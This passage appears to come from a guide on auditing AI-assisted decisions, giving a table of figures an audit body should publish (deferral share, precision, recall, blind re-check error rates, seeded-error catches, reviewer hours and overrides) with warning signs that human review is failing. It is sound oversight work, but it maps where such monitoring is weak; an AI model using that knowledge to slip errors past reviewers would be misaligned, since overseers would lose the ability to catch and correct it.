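An audit body should publish the following figures for each type of judgment, along with the sample sizes, dates and AI version.

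| Figure | In the 10,000-judgment example | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Share handed back, and how many of those cases nobody reached | 10%, none unread | Cases pass by default when time runs out |
| Precision and gain over random deferral | 15%, 5 times | The gain is close to 1 |
| Error rate in blind re-checks of the AI's own verdicts | 10 in 600, or 0.8% to 3% | The upper end exceeds the accepted risk, or the sample predates the current version |
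| Recall | 50%, with a range of 35% to 68% | The body calculated it only from errors that came to light by themselves |
| Errors corrected and sound verdicts spoiled by reviewers | 110 and 20 | The second number approaches the first |
| Seeded errors caught | 30 of 40 | Reviewers catch far more seeded errors than real ones |
| Reviewers' hours per case, with the override rate | Depends on the work; 13% | Hours fall and overrides disappear while precision stays the same |
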